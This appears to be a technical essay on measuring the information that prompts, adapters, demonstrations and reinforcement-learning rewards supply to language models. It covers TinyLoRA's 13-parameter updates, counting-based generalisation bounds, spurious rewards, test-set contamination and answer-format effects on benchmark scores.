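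A language model can partly predict these texts, so 7,168 tokens carry much less than 7,168 × 11 bits. If the texts averaged 3 bits per token under the model without the vectors, the vectors would have supplied about 21,500 bits, or 0.66 per trained number. That is still below LoRA's rate but more than three times the figure in the table. The vectors also had to reproduce only one text, whereas the prompt on the small model had to work for all 64 sequences.

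Sixteen tokens of ordinary text can supply far less information than a trained prompt of the same length. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so one token can convey at most 17 bits and sixteen can convey at most 272. An evaluator who reports only "a prompt of 16 tokens" therefore omits the most important detail, which is whether the prompt was written or trained.

### A limit on memorisation

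Evaluators usually worry that a high score on the training problems comes from something peculiar to those problems, which is a narrower concern than capacity. If an intervention is short enough, a simple counting argument can rule out that explanation.

Suppose 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses. On average, one gets all ten right by luck. Picking that person out takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A perfect record found by searching that many guessers is no evidence of skill. With 1,000 tosses, the best of 1,024 guessers would get only a little over half right, so a 90% record would be remarkable.

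Training searches in the same way. An intervention of n bits selects one of at most 2ⁿ updates. Take any one of them, chosen before anyone has seen the N training problems. Its training score is an average over N independent problems, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far such an average can stray:

P(training score − true score ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2Nε²)

The true score is the expected score on new problems from the same source. With 2ⁿ updates on the list, the probability that at least one of them strays this far is at most 2ⁿ times as large. Setting 2ⁿ exp(−2Nε²) equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

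ε = √((n ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2N))

With probability at least 1 − δ, no update on the list, including whichever one training found, has a training score more than ε above its true score.

The 13-parameter update has n = 208, and GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems. With δ = 0.05, the top of the fraction is 144.2 + 3.0 = 147.2, the bottom is 15,000, and ε is 0.099, or about 10 points. If an update of this size scored 91% on the training problems, its true score would be at least 81%. Greater certainty raises this limit only slightly, to 10.3 points with δ at one in a million.

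A 208-bit update could store only about 30 answers at 7 bits each, but it can produce a ten-point gain without storing whole answers. If the model already gets a problem right half the time, shifting it towards the right answer takes at most one bit, and a search through 2²⁰⁸ updates can find one that happens to do this for many such problems at once.

The bound soon becomes uninformative as updates get longer. For the same 7,500 problems, an update of 4,358 bits has a limit of 45 points, and at about 21,600 bits, or 2.9 bits per problem, the limit reaches 100 points and excludes nothing. Even the attention adapter with 37,000 parameters takes far more bits than that. The bound depends only on the ratio of n to N, though, so a long description can still give a meaningful bound when the dataset is enormous. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*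 (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) gives a meaningful bound for the whole of LLaMA2-70B, at 2 to 4 bits per weight, using a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. This bound applies to predicting the next token in contexts from the training data. The paper also reports that compressing a model damages its recall of memorised facts sooner than its performance on regular patterns, which would be expected if facts take up more bits.

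Measured capacity should not replace n in the formula, because it is a lower bound on what an adapter can hold and the formula needs an upper bound. For instance, a rank-1 adapter with a measured capacity of 2.4 bits per parameter should still be counted at 32. To claim a smaller n, the experimenter must write the update in that many bits per parameter and then score the shortened version.

### Choices that need bits of their own

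The list of 2ⁿ updates must not depend on the training problems, so n has to include the bits needed to specify every choice anyone made after looking at them. If an experimenter tries seven random projections and keeps the one with the best training score, each projection gives a different list, and identifying the one she used adds log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits. For the 208-bit update, this raises the limit from 9.9 points to 10.0.

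A sweep over seven learning rates adds no bits if n is the length of the finished update, because the bound already covers every possible update of that length, including the results of all seven runs. If n instead counts what went into the training, such as the rewards, the sweep adds 2.8 bits, since the same rewards lead to a different model at each learning rate.

Forgetting a few choices of this kind hardly matters, but serious errors come from using a list that the training data shaped. For instance, the 384 numbers that Zhang and colleagues trained do not give a valid n, because the directions came from training on the same task.

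The frozen model must also be independent of the training problems. If its pre-training data included them, it may produce memorized correct answers even with an empty update, and then the bound does not apply. GSM8K has been public for years, so this is a real concern for the 10-point figure above.

### Bounds for reinforcement learning

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies this reasoning to Qwen3.5-4B in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and Text-to-SQL (turning a question into a database query).

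An ordinary LoRA adapter takes far too many bits to give a useful bound, even at rank 1 and however coarsely the researchers rounded its numbers. So they used a large adapter for the search, a rank-64 teacher trained by RLVR, and then trained a small student adapter to copy the result. The student had only 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the model, 3,984 in all. It generated its own answers, and training pushed its probability for each token towards the teacher's. The researchers then rounded every number to one of five levels and compressed the list of levels with arithmetic coding. The students kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy.

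The bound depends only on the student's length, not on how anyone found the update, so the researchers were right to add no bits for trying three learning rates. They added 80 bits for the values of the five levels and 4 bits for the number of levels, which they chose from ten options, because each number of levels defines a different list.

RLVR adds a difficulty of its own. A language model chooses its tokens at random, so the same update may solve a problem once and fail the next time. To deal with this, Zhu and colleagues draw all the random numbers in advance, one for each possible token at each step, add them to the model's scaled logits and take the token with the highest sum. With the right distribution of random numbers (the Gumbel distribution), this is equivalent to ordinary sampling. The answer now depends only on the problem, the random numbers and the update, and counting works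 as before. If C is the compressed length in bits and k the number of answers per problem, the limit becomes

(1 + 1/√k) · √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2N))

The term 2 ln C is needed because updates differ in length, so the code must also mark where each one ends. With k = 64, the factor in front is 1.125. The researchers scored a sample of 4,096 problems instead of the whole training set, which adds about 2 points. The last column below shows the total from these formulas.

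| Domain | Training problems | Update (bits) | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 11 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 8 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6 |

The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above that of the unmodified model, depending on the domain. An update of under a kilobyte therefore produced gains that must carry over to new problems of the same kind if the theorem's assumptions hold. One of those assumptions is open to doubt because the training data came largely from collections that were public before Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026, so the frozen model may have already seen some of the problems.

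A separate test set would give a tighter guarantee without counting bits, and is the better choice when fresh problems are available. If nobody used the test problems to choose the update, the limit doesn't depend on the update's length, and with 4,096 problems and 64 answers to each it is about 2.4 points. The counting bound is useful when there are no fresh problems, and it also explains why very short interventions tend to generalise.

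Zhu and colleagues go further and write that their method "endows the base model with new capabilities". The bound does not support the word "new". On Text-to-SQL, the unmodified model got only about 5% right, but any answer that didn't put the final query between particular tags failed, however good the query was. Some of the gain may therefore have come from learning the format.

Their tests across domains also suggest that the ability was latent in the frozen model. The update trained on mathematics raised the guaranteed score on general knowledge to 25.9 points above the unmodified model's score. The general questions included medicine and law, which maths problems don't teach, so the facts must have been in the frozen weights. Both domains required the final answer in a box, and the update may have taught the model to put it there, or to reason for longer first. This is better evidence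 of latent ability than the bound is, because the training data could not have supplied the facts needed to answer the questions.

The bound also holds for an ability that the frozen weights certainly lacked. For example, the LeNet with random weights could only guess at digits before its 290 numbers were trained. If 8 bits were enough for each number, the update would take 2,320 bits, and with 60,000 training images, accuracy on new digits could be at most 12 points below training accuracy. A training accuracy of 89% would then guarantee at least 77% on new digits.

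## What demonstrations and rewards supply

Besides measuring the finished update, we can count the information used to train it. An update cannot contain more information about a task than its training data and rewards provided, however large the file is.

A demonstration (an example answer for supervised fine-tuning) supplies as many bits as the total code length of its tokens. Thinking Machines estimates that this is usually about one bit per token, so a worked solution of 1,000 tokens supplies about 1,000 bits, compared with at most one bit for a right-or-wrong mark.

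### Bits per answer

Thinking Machines derives the one-bit limit for policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement-learning algorithms that includes GRPO. After each sampled answer, such a method computes an update

G = S · A

S is the direction in weight space that makes the sampled answer more likely, and A, the advantage, is the answer's reward minus the average reward. The model and the sampled answer fully determine S, so S reveals nothing about which answers the marking program accepts. Everything G reveals about the marking rule R therefore comes through A:

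I(G; R | history) ≤ H(A)

The left side is the number of bits that G provides about R to someone who already knows the model and its training so far. H(A) is the entropy of A, the average number of bits it takes to send its value. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the entropy of a right-or-wrong mark is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass/fail mark supplies an average of 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at p = 0.9 and 0.08 bits at p = 0.01. It supplies no information if the model never succeeds.

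By this count, even a large reinforcement-learning run supplies little information. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero produced 5.3 million marked answers in training, so the marks supplied at most 5.3 million bits. About 5,300 demonstrations of 1,000 tokens would supply as much. Thinking Machines notes that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods, since an algorithm that also learned to predict its environment could learn more from each attempt.

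One bit per answer is still an overestimate when the model answers the same problem many times. Thinking Machines counts 32 bits for 32 answers to one problem in its own maths experiment, but anyone who knows the correct answer can work out all 32 marks. If the correct answer is one of 1,000 equally plausible numbers, the marks together supply at most 10 bits, so the whole run of 10,000 problems supplies at most 100,000 bits, not 320,000. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) similarly finds that the information grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers per problem.

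The count for demonstrations also needs correcting, because much of their code length has nothing to do with solving the problem. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a correct solution supplies log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of useful information, however long the solution is. The model would need about 1,000 attempts to find a correct solution by sampling. Marking each attempt right or wrong would supply about 0.011 bits, for a total of about 11 bits. The demonstration supplies roughly the same useful information in one example, along with many bits about wording.

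*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that calls itself speculative, uses this difference to explain why reinforcement learning can improve a language model within ten training steps. The few bits in the rewards all concern success at the task, while most of the bits in ordinary text concern something else. On this view, reinforcement learning works only when the frozen model is already a few bits away from success, and it could not teach a model a language from scratch. As evidence, the post points out that fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers works less well than policy-gradient training, even though it gives the model a target at every token. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only outside information is which answers succeeded. Because the comparison is between two ways of using the same few bits, it is weak evidence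 about demonstrations from other sources.

### How TinyLoRA works

If reinforcement learning supplies so few bits, a very small update should be able to store them. Morris and colleagues tested this with TinyLoRA, the adapter they used to get their 13-parameter result.

TinyLoRA first applies singular value decomposition to a frozen weight matrix W. This splits the matrix into simple parts, each of which responds to one input direction, multiplies by a strength and writes the result along one output direction. TinyLoRA keeps the two strongest parts, with their input directions in V, their strengths in Σ and their output directions in U. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, puts a small trained matrix R between them:

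W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

With two parts, R has only four entries, and training them changes how the matrix combines directions that it already uses heavily. TinyLoRA goes further by building R from fixed random 2 × 2 matrices P₁, P₂ and so on, and training only the amount of each:

R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ

With u = 1, each weight matrix needs one trained number. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven such matrices in each, so it needs 196 numbers. Sharing a number among several matrices lowers the total. For example, using one number for every 16 matrices takes 13 numbers.

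The directions come from the frozen weights and a random draw, not from the maths problems, so the count of 13 is fair in a way that Zhang and colleagues' count of 384 was not. Morris and colleagues did choose some settings by experiment, such as keeping only two parts of each matrix, but these add just a few bits.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on GSM8K with reinforcement learning, scored 91% with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120. With supervised fine-tuning, it scored 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters, and it needed at least a million to reach its best score.

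### An uncertain baseline

The paper gives two scores for the untrained 7B model, and the size of these gains depends on which is used. The text gives 76%, so training 13 parameters adds 15 points. A later table gives 88.2%, and lists 76.0% as the score of the smaller 3B model. Measured from 88.2%, reinforcement learning added only about 3 points, and supervised fine-tuning lowered the score by 5.

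The 88.2% comes from another research group, so the two values may differ because of different prompts or scoring rules rather than an error. In that case, changing the test conditions shifted the untrained model's score by 12 points, nearly as much as the 15 points credited to training. Either way, GSM8K is a poor test for this model because it leaves little room for improvement.

The same table has results on harder tests after training on 8,523 difficult maths problems. MATH500 contains 500 competition problems, and AIME24 is the 2024 edition of a US competition for strong school students. The average also includes GSM8K and three other maths tests. The last column uses the measure from *Quantifying Elicitation*, which is the share of the performance gap between the untrained and fully fine-tuned models that the training closes.

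| Model | Trained numbers | MATH500 | AIME24 | Average of six tests | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0 | 55.0 | 2.1 | 32.7 | – |
| | 16 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 37.1 | 29% |
| | 252 | 66.4 | 13.3 | 45.0 | 80% |
| | all | 69.0 | 15.0 | 48.0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 | – |
| | 13 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 | 66% |
| | 196 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 | 87% |
| | all | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 | 100% |
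| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | 63.6 | 13.3 | 37.2 | – |
| | 196 | 62.0 | 20.0 | 43.7 | 29% |
| | 392 | 74.8 | 26.7 | 52.8 | 70% |
| | all | 80.2 | 40.0 | 59.5 | 100% |

The gains on MATH500 are large enough to take seriously. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the scores for 13 numbers and full fine-tuning differ by about one question. The untrained and fully fine-tuned scores again come from the other group, so the same doubt about test conditions applies to this table.

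### Model size and model family

A similar number of parameters recovers more of the gap in a larger model. Sixteen parameters recovered 29% of it in the 3B model, while 13 recovered 66% in the 7B model. Morris and colleagues found the same trend across the Qwen2.5-Instruct family and suggest that a handful of parameters may be enough to train models with trillions of weights for many tasks.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports a similar pattern with demonstrations. Fine-tuning on only 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 recovered much of the reasoning performance of the 32B version of Qwen2.5-Instruct, but the 1.5B and 7B versions gained little or got worse. Their validation loss still improved, so they learned to predict such traces better without reasoning better. Larger models also allow larger adapters, but the 32B model still gained substantially from a rank-1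 LoRA with 0.03% as many trainable parameters. By TinyLoRA's standards, 29 traces still supply a lot of information. If each ran to 5,000 tokens at one bit per token, the total would be 145,000 bits.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B doesn't fit the idea that a more capable model needs a smaller update. It had extra training in mathematics, yet a 196-parameter update recovered only 29% of its gap, compared with 87% for the general 7B model. Unlike the general model, it had not been trained to follow instructions, so it may have needed more parameters to learn how to present an answer. If so, the parameter count depends as much on whether a model can already present answers properly as on its mathematical ability.

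Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance on GSM8K. Llama reached 85% with 500 parameters and barely improved with fewer than five, whereas a single parameter raised Qwen's score by 4 or 5 points. Either Qwen has more latent mathematical ability, or it was trained on more problems like these. Thinking Machines used Llama for its main reinforcement-learning experiments because Qwen's pre-training data makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning has added. Rank-1 LoRA still matched full fine-tuning on Llama, but it trained 3 million parameters.

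### The reward budget for GSM8K

GSM8K has 7,500 training problems, and the model answered each one four times in each of three passes. This produced 90,000 rewards of at most one bit each, or at most 90,000 bits in total. The correct answers determine the rewards, so the limit tightens to the information in those answers, which is 52,500 bits at 7 bits each. The update file holds only 208 bits, so the finished model received at most that much information from the rewards, or about 0.03 bits per problem.

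Supervised fine-tuning used the same file, but its training data contained far more information. If the example solutions averaged 100 tokens at one bit each, they contained 750,000 bits, about 3,600 times what the file holds. Morris and colleagues think this explains the difference in scores, because supervised fine-tuning fills the file's limited capacity with irrelevant details of the solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model samples new answers on every pass, so features that lead to success earn rewards repeatedly, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out.

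This is plausible, but the experiment changed both the training method and the source of the solutions. The model imitated somebody else's solutions in supervised fine-tuning and learned from its own attempts in reinforcement learning. An update of 13 numbers may be too small for the model to learn an unfamiliar style, however many bits the demonstrations contain. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on the model's own answers might give different results.

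### What each method stores

In their addition experiment, Tan and colleagues measured the stored information directly. Supervised fine-tuning stored 193 bits of information specific to the training examples, about three times the 57 bits that GRPO stored. That ratio is approximate because the control adapters for supervised training varied by 36 bits between runs. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, already solved 77% of such problems before training, and both methods raised this to about 94%.

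A second task shows the difference more clearly. The model had to read a field, such as an employee's ID, from a made-up personnel record. The researchers also planted training questions about secrets, such as the code of a user whose record never appeared. The model could answer these questions only if the adapter had stored the secret. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits in two-digit secrets and 60% of the bits in eight-digit ones. GRPO stored none of the bits in either case, although both methods reached 100% on the ordinary questions.

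GRPO failed because a reward can only confirm an answer that the model has produced. A two-digit secret had an average code length of 9.1 bits under the frozen model, so the model would produce it about once in 550 (2^9.1) attempts. For a secret planted 64 times, GRPO sampled 1,536 answers, which should give about three matches. The actual count ranged from 0 to 10, and the average code length fell only to 8.9 bits. An eight-digit secret would take around 90 million attempts, and GRPO never produced one, whereas a demonstration would have supplied the secret's 26 bits at once.

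The addition task yielded 57 bits because the model often produced the correct sum, and each time it did, the reward reinforced the complete answer. The one-bit limit applies only to the information in the marks. The adapter can store more than that because the rest of the text it stores comes from the model's own samples.

Success in a short reinforcement-learning run is some evidence of latent ability, because the model must have produced rewarded answers fairly often from the start for there to be anything to reinforce. Longer runs give weaker evidence, since success on easy problems can make success on harder ones more likely, and over millions of answers a model may learn to do something it could not do at the beginning.

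### Training on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced the data much further in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning on a single geometry problem, and its score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score.

Another problem that worked about as well is to find the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. The label is 12.8, though 12.7 is more accurate. The untrained model could already do every step except the last, a cube root. It gave 12.7 in 58% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6%.

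A single training example can supply more than one bit. Each batch contained 128 copies of the problem, and the model sampled eight answers to each copy, or 1,024 answers per step. By the best checkpoint, at step 1,860, it had received 1.9 million marks, but all of them follow from the label, 12.8. The frozen model gave that answer a probability of 6.3%, so the label supplied 4 bits. The problem's text adds perhaps 100 bits, the choice among 1,209 problems adds 10, and the choice of checkpoint adds at most 11. Someone with the frozen model and the training program could therefore repeat the run from fewer than 200 bits, even though it updates all the model's weights.

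Most of the gain did not even require the label, as runs with other training signals on the same problem show:

| Training signal | Best MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0 |
| Entropy term only, no reward | 63.4 |
| Label 12.8 | 74.8 |
| Label 12.7 | 73.4 |
| Label 4 | 57.0 |
| Label 929725 | 64.4 |

The entropy term in the training objective makes the model spread its probability over more tokens. It contains no information about mathematics, yet on its own it produced 27 of the 39 points. The label 929725 gave almost the same score as no reward, because the model never produced that number and so never received a reward. The label 4, which the model sometimes produced, gave a lower score than no reward.

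Accuracy on the single geometry problem approached 100% within 100 steps, so almost every mark after that was "right" and carried little information. The average score over six maths tests still rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Those later gains must have come mostly from the model's own varied attempts.

Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement to format. In one case, the untrained model repeated a stray word and never reached a final answer, a problem that almost any training fixes. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already give final answers, improved only from 40.8% to 45.8% after training on the wind problem. Format probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since the better single examples produced gains beyond it.

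### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, which supply zero bits about the task. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, random rewards raised MATH500 accuracy by 21.4 points and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Correct rewards therefore raised accuracy by only 7.7 points more than rewards that carried no information about the task.

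GRPO's clipping rule makes a model trained on random rewards more certain of what it already tended to write. Without the rule, random rewards might be expected to push each token's probability up as often as down and so have no overall effect. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains the rule's effect using a typical clipping limit of 20%. Once a token's probability has moved 20% from its old value, GRPO ignores rewards that would push it further in the same direction. For a token with probability 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the pushes roughly cancel. For a token with probability 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can reach 1.02, so the rule stops downward pushes but never upward ones, and the token becomes more likely.

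Whether that improves the score depends on what the model already tends to do. Llama and OLMo2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse under random rewards. Shao and colleagues believe that clipping strengthens Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, while Wu and colleagues believe it strengthens the recall of memorised answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports an objection to both explanations: that the clipping effect is too small to matter and the gains come from a strong model's general ability.

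*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pre-training and one from 5 billion tokens into the next stage, mid-training. Both checkpoints received the same stored answers, the same random rewards and the same initial adapter, but the outcomes differed. The difference must therefore come from the frozen weights, and 5 billion tokens on top of 3.9 trillion were enough to cause it. The experiment does not show whether those tokens taught the model a skill or exposed it to test problems.

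### Style, length or memory

Three things that need few bits could account for much of these gains: longer answers, a better answer format and recall of test problems.

Morris and colleagues favour longer answers as the explanation for the gains. In their runs, larger updates earned higher rewards and produced longer responses. But the one-example experiments count against length as a general explanation. When the model was trained on the wind problem alone, its answers to that problem became much longer only after about 1,300 steps, after most of the gain. When it was trained on 1,209 problems, its answers became shorter during training, and the final scores were just as good.

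The evidence for format is stronger. Wu and colleagues found that putting questions into Qwen's official chat template, the standard conversation format, sharply lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Much of the model's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought it back to the level that the untrained model reached without the template. Scores also depend on how the scoring program extracts answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), which examines how much of the gain outside the training domain is answer format, describes a rule in Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code. If the correct answer is a letter from A to E and the program has extracted something else, it searches the text for a letter. A stricter program would mark the same response wrong.

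To test for memorization, Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, and Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Qwen also answered 53.6% of the problems correctly without seeing the rest of the question. On LiveMathBench, a more recent set of problems, neither model completed any problems word for word. These results are hard to explain unless Qwen's training data included MATH500 problems.

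Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, with five or ten steps, that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on these, while random rewards gave no reliable gain. They conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the success of random rewards. The experiment supports this but does not prove it, because long calculations with decimals test a different skill from competition problems, and the rewards also differed. Exact answers were too rare, so the researchers gave partial credit based on how close the answer was, which means a correct reward could carry more than one bit.

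*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the conclusion. It attributes the effect of clipping under random rewards mainly to changes in entropy, and argues that its training data is clean because none of its datasets appear among the published training sources of Qwen2.5-Math. That argument is weak for MATH500 because the model can recite the test itself. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, since the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. It also reports that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, as we would expect if they came from contamination, because that test was released after Qwen2.5.

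In this audit, Qwen2.5-7B was given 60% of each problem and completed the rest for 21% of MATH500 and 34% of problems from AMC, another school competition, but only 0.4% of Minerva Math, a set of 272 university-level questions. Morris and colleagues found that a TinyLoRA update of 13 numbers recovered about three-quarters of the gap on MATH500 and AMC, but only 11% on Minerva. This pattern would be expected if the smallest update mostly helped the model recall problems it had seen, though Minerva's questions also differ in subject and answer format. An update of 196 numbers, or 3,136 bits, recovered 88% of the gap on Minerva, so leaked test problems probably do not explain all the gains from such small updates.

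## The shortest program that adapts a model to a task

Researchers usually count prompts in tokens, training sets in examples and adapters in parameters, so their sizes are hard to compare. Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead write each intervention as a complete program that makes the frozen model perform the task, and they measure the program's length in bits.

They wanted to settle a dispute about the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *LIMA* (2023) introduced. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that alignment, the later training that turns it into an assistant, mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model, and *LIMA* collected 1,000 for this purpose. Other supporters pointed out that fine-tuning can work with very few trained parameters,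 or that a good prompt can make a model follow instructions without any training.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that this evidence comes mainly from chatbot conversation, where changing a model's style can help a lot. On tasks such as mathematics, performance kept rising as the researchers added fine-tuning examples. But neither side had defined "knowledge" or "capability", so supporters could cite the gains from the first thousand examples and critics could cite the further gains from the next thousand.

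### Task complexity

In the definition that Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose, a task consists of the possible inputs, the probability of each, and a scoring rule. For school maths, the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its expected mark on a randomly drawn problem. The complexity of task T at score δ is the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

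C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

This program has to be self-contained. If it may also read the weights θ of a frozen model, the shortest one usually gets shorter, and its length is the conditional complexity C(T_δ | θ). The reduction is the information that the model holds about the task:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

This information is never negative, because a program can ignore the weights. It also cannot exceed the compressed length of the weights by more than a small constant, because a self-contained program could include the compressed weights.

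The subtraction handles the multiple-choice test on which the longest option is always right. A few hundred bits of code can pick the longest option without any model, so C(T_δ) is already tiny and the model holds almost no information about the task. Reading handwritten digits is also fairly simple in this sense, because a program can regenerate LeNet's random starting weights from a seed and store only a few hundred trained numbers. For school maths, nobody knows of a short program that works without a language model.

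Task complexity extends an idea from 1965, when Andrey Kolmogorov defined the complexity of a string as the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them, while a million random digits have high complexity because the program has to contain the digits. Task complexity covers any number of inputs instead of one string, and it allows partial success instead of requiring an exact copy.

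It also shares two awkward properties with Kolmogorov's measure. No general procedure can find the shortest program, so experiments can only report the shortest one found so far. The length also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every task's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This constant hardly matters for a program of a billion bits, but it could exceed the entire length of a 4,358-bit program.

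Under these definitions, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks that are complex without a pre-trained model need only a short program with one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide how short the program must be or how high it must score, so they plot the best score they found at each program length.

### Writing an intervention as a program

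They built three kinds of program, all of which load the same frozen weights.

A prompt program contains a few solved examples, sometimes with a description of the task, and places them in front of every question. A data program contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before the model answers any questions. An adapter program contains weights trained beforehand, usually LoRA matrices at 16 bits per number. One variant, Bayesian-LoRA, also learns how many numbers each matrix needs and how precise they must be.

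The prompt and data programs store their text in compressed form, using arithmetic coding with the frozen model's probabilities. The model therefore reduces the space needed to store the examples and then learns from them. In the pseudocode for data programs, the program decompresses each batch using the model as trained so far, as in a prequential code.

The length of a program includes its Python script and the stored examples or weights. It does not include the libraries, the model's tokenizer, the computing time or the search for the program. Someone could therefore make a program look shorter by hiding a whole solution in a library. The researchers say they did not do this, and the most specialised library they used only does arithmetic coding with language models.

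Most of the length of the shortest programs is code. The script for a prompt program takes 3,704 bits. The program that brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K was 4,358 bits long, so if it was a prompt program, as most of the shortest ones were, its prompt took up only 654 bits, or about 82 bytes. The program that runs the unmodified model takes 2,952 bits, so the improvement added about 1,400 bits. If the added part included a prompt of that size, more than half of it was instructions for unpacking and using the prompt.

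### How the score rises with length

Longer programs brought much smaller gains. At 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K, and even the largest programs hardly improved on that. Going from 72.2% to 78.4% took about 275 times as many bits as reaching 72.2%. Supporters of the hypothesis had been describing the large gains from short programs, while critics had been describing the small further gains from long ones.

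A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score on English-to-French translation from 22.63 to 34.43. BLEU measures how closely the output matches a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. If this was also a prompt program, the prompt itself took 288 bits, far too few to teach any French. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that software can check, the best scores required slightly more than 10 million bits.

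Prompts gave the best scores at the shortest program lengths, training data at intermediate lengths, and adapters at the longest. This order partly reflects how Vergara-Browne and colleagues stored each kind of program. They counted adapters at 16 bits per parameter, although Tan and colleagues found that LoRA stores at most about 3.4 bits per parameter. They also left out zip compression, which shortened the models' weights by about 20% when they tried it. Adapters can be far smaller than the ones in these experiments, since the 208-bit update from Morris and colleagues is much shorter than any of the scripts. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten the programs by combining a little training data with a few trained weights, but this gave no improvement. They could not tell whether their curve was already close to the limit or the method was poor.

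Program length also changes how to interpret a narrower test of the hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts knowledge as superficial if changes to the output layer alone can recover it. On GSM8K, such changes closed only part of the gap, which the researchers took as evidence that alignment is not entirely superficial. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B, the resulting programs were long and scored poorly. Other interventions scored better with fewer bits, so the poor result reflects the limits of changing only the output layer more than the amount of information the task requires.

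### How much of the early gain is answer format

The low starting scores on GSM8K, all below 30%, need checking before an evaluator credits a few hundred bits with eliciting mathematical ability. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, gives the 32B model an average of 48.4 on a group of maths tests at the same stage of training. That average is not directly comparable with a GSM8K score, but GSM8K is one of the easier maths tests, so a score below 30% is surprising. The difference may come from the prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used a minimal template, whereas developers commonly show a pre-trained model a few solved examples. The short program may partly have recovered a score that the unmodified model could already reach under ordinary test conditions.

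A solved example can prompt a model to reason step by step and show it where to write the answer. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Zongye Lyu measures how much the answer format can matter. He used multiple-choice tests outside mathematics to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. He scored the same outputs twice, first with answer-reading programs from public code and then with one that accepts an answer stated either in a box or in the running text. On 500 science questions, one model gained 30.6 points when only boxed answers counted, but 9.8 when answers in the running text also counted. Across four pairs of 7B models, 82% of the reported gain came from a change of format.

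This percentage does not transfer directly to Olmo3. On GSM8K, Lyu found almost no gain from formatting, because his models nearly always boxed their answers even before reinforcement learning. In a 32B pair with a different training recipe, formatting also explained almost none of the gain on multiple-choice tests. The effect depends on whether the unmodified model writes its answers where the scoring program reads them. Re-scoring Olmo3's stored outputs with Lyu's method would show whether Olmo3 does, without new training.

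Other experiments suggest that models learn format first and improve further later. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly learned answer formatting in the first 15 steps of reinforcement learning, whether the rewards depended on correct answers or only on format. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for any final answer the marking program could read, right or wrong, its scores rose substantially, though less than with rewards for correct answers. In their one-example runs, the MATH500 score kept improving after the share of boxed answers had levelled off.

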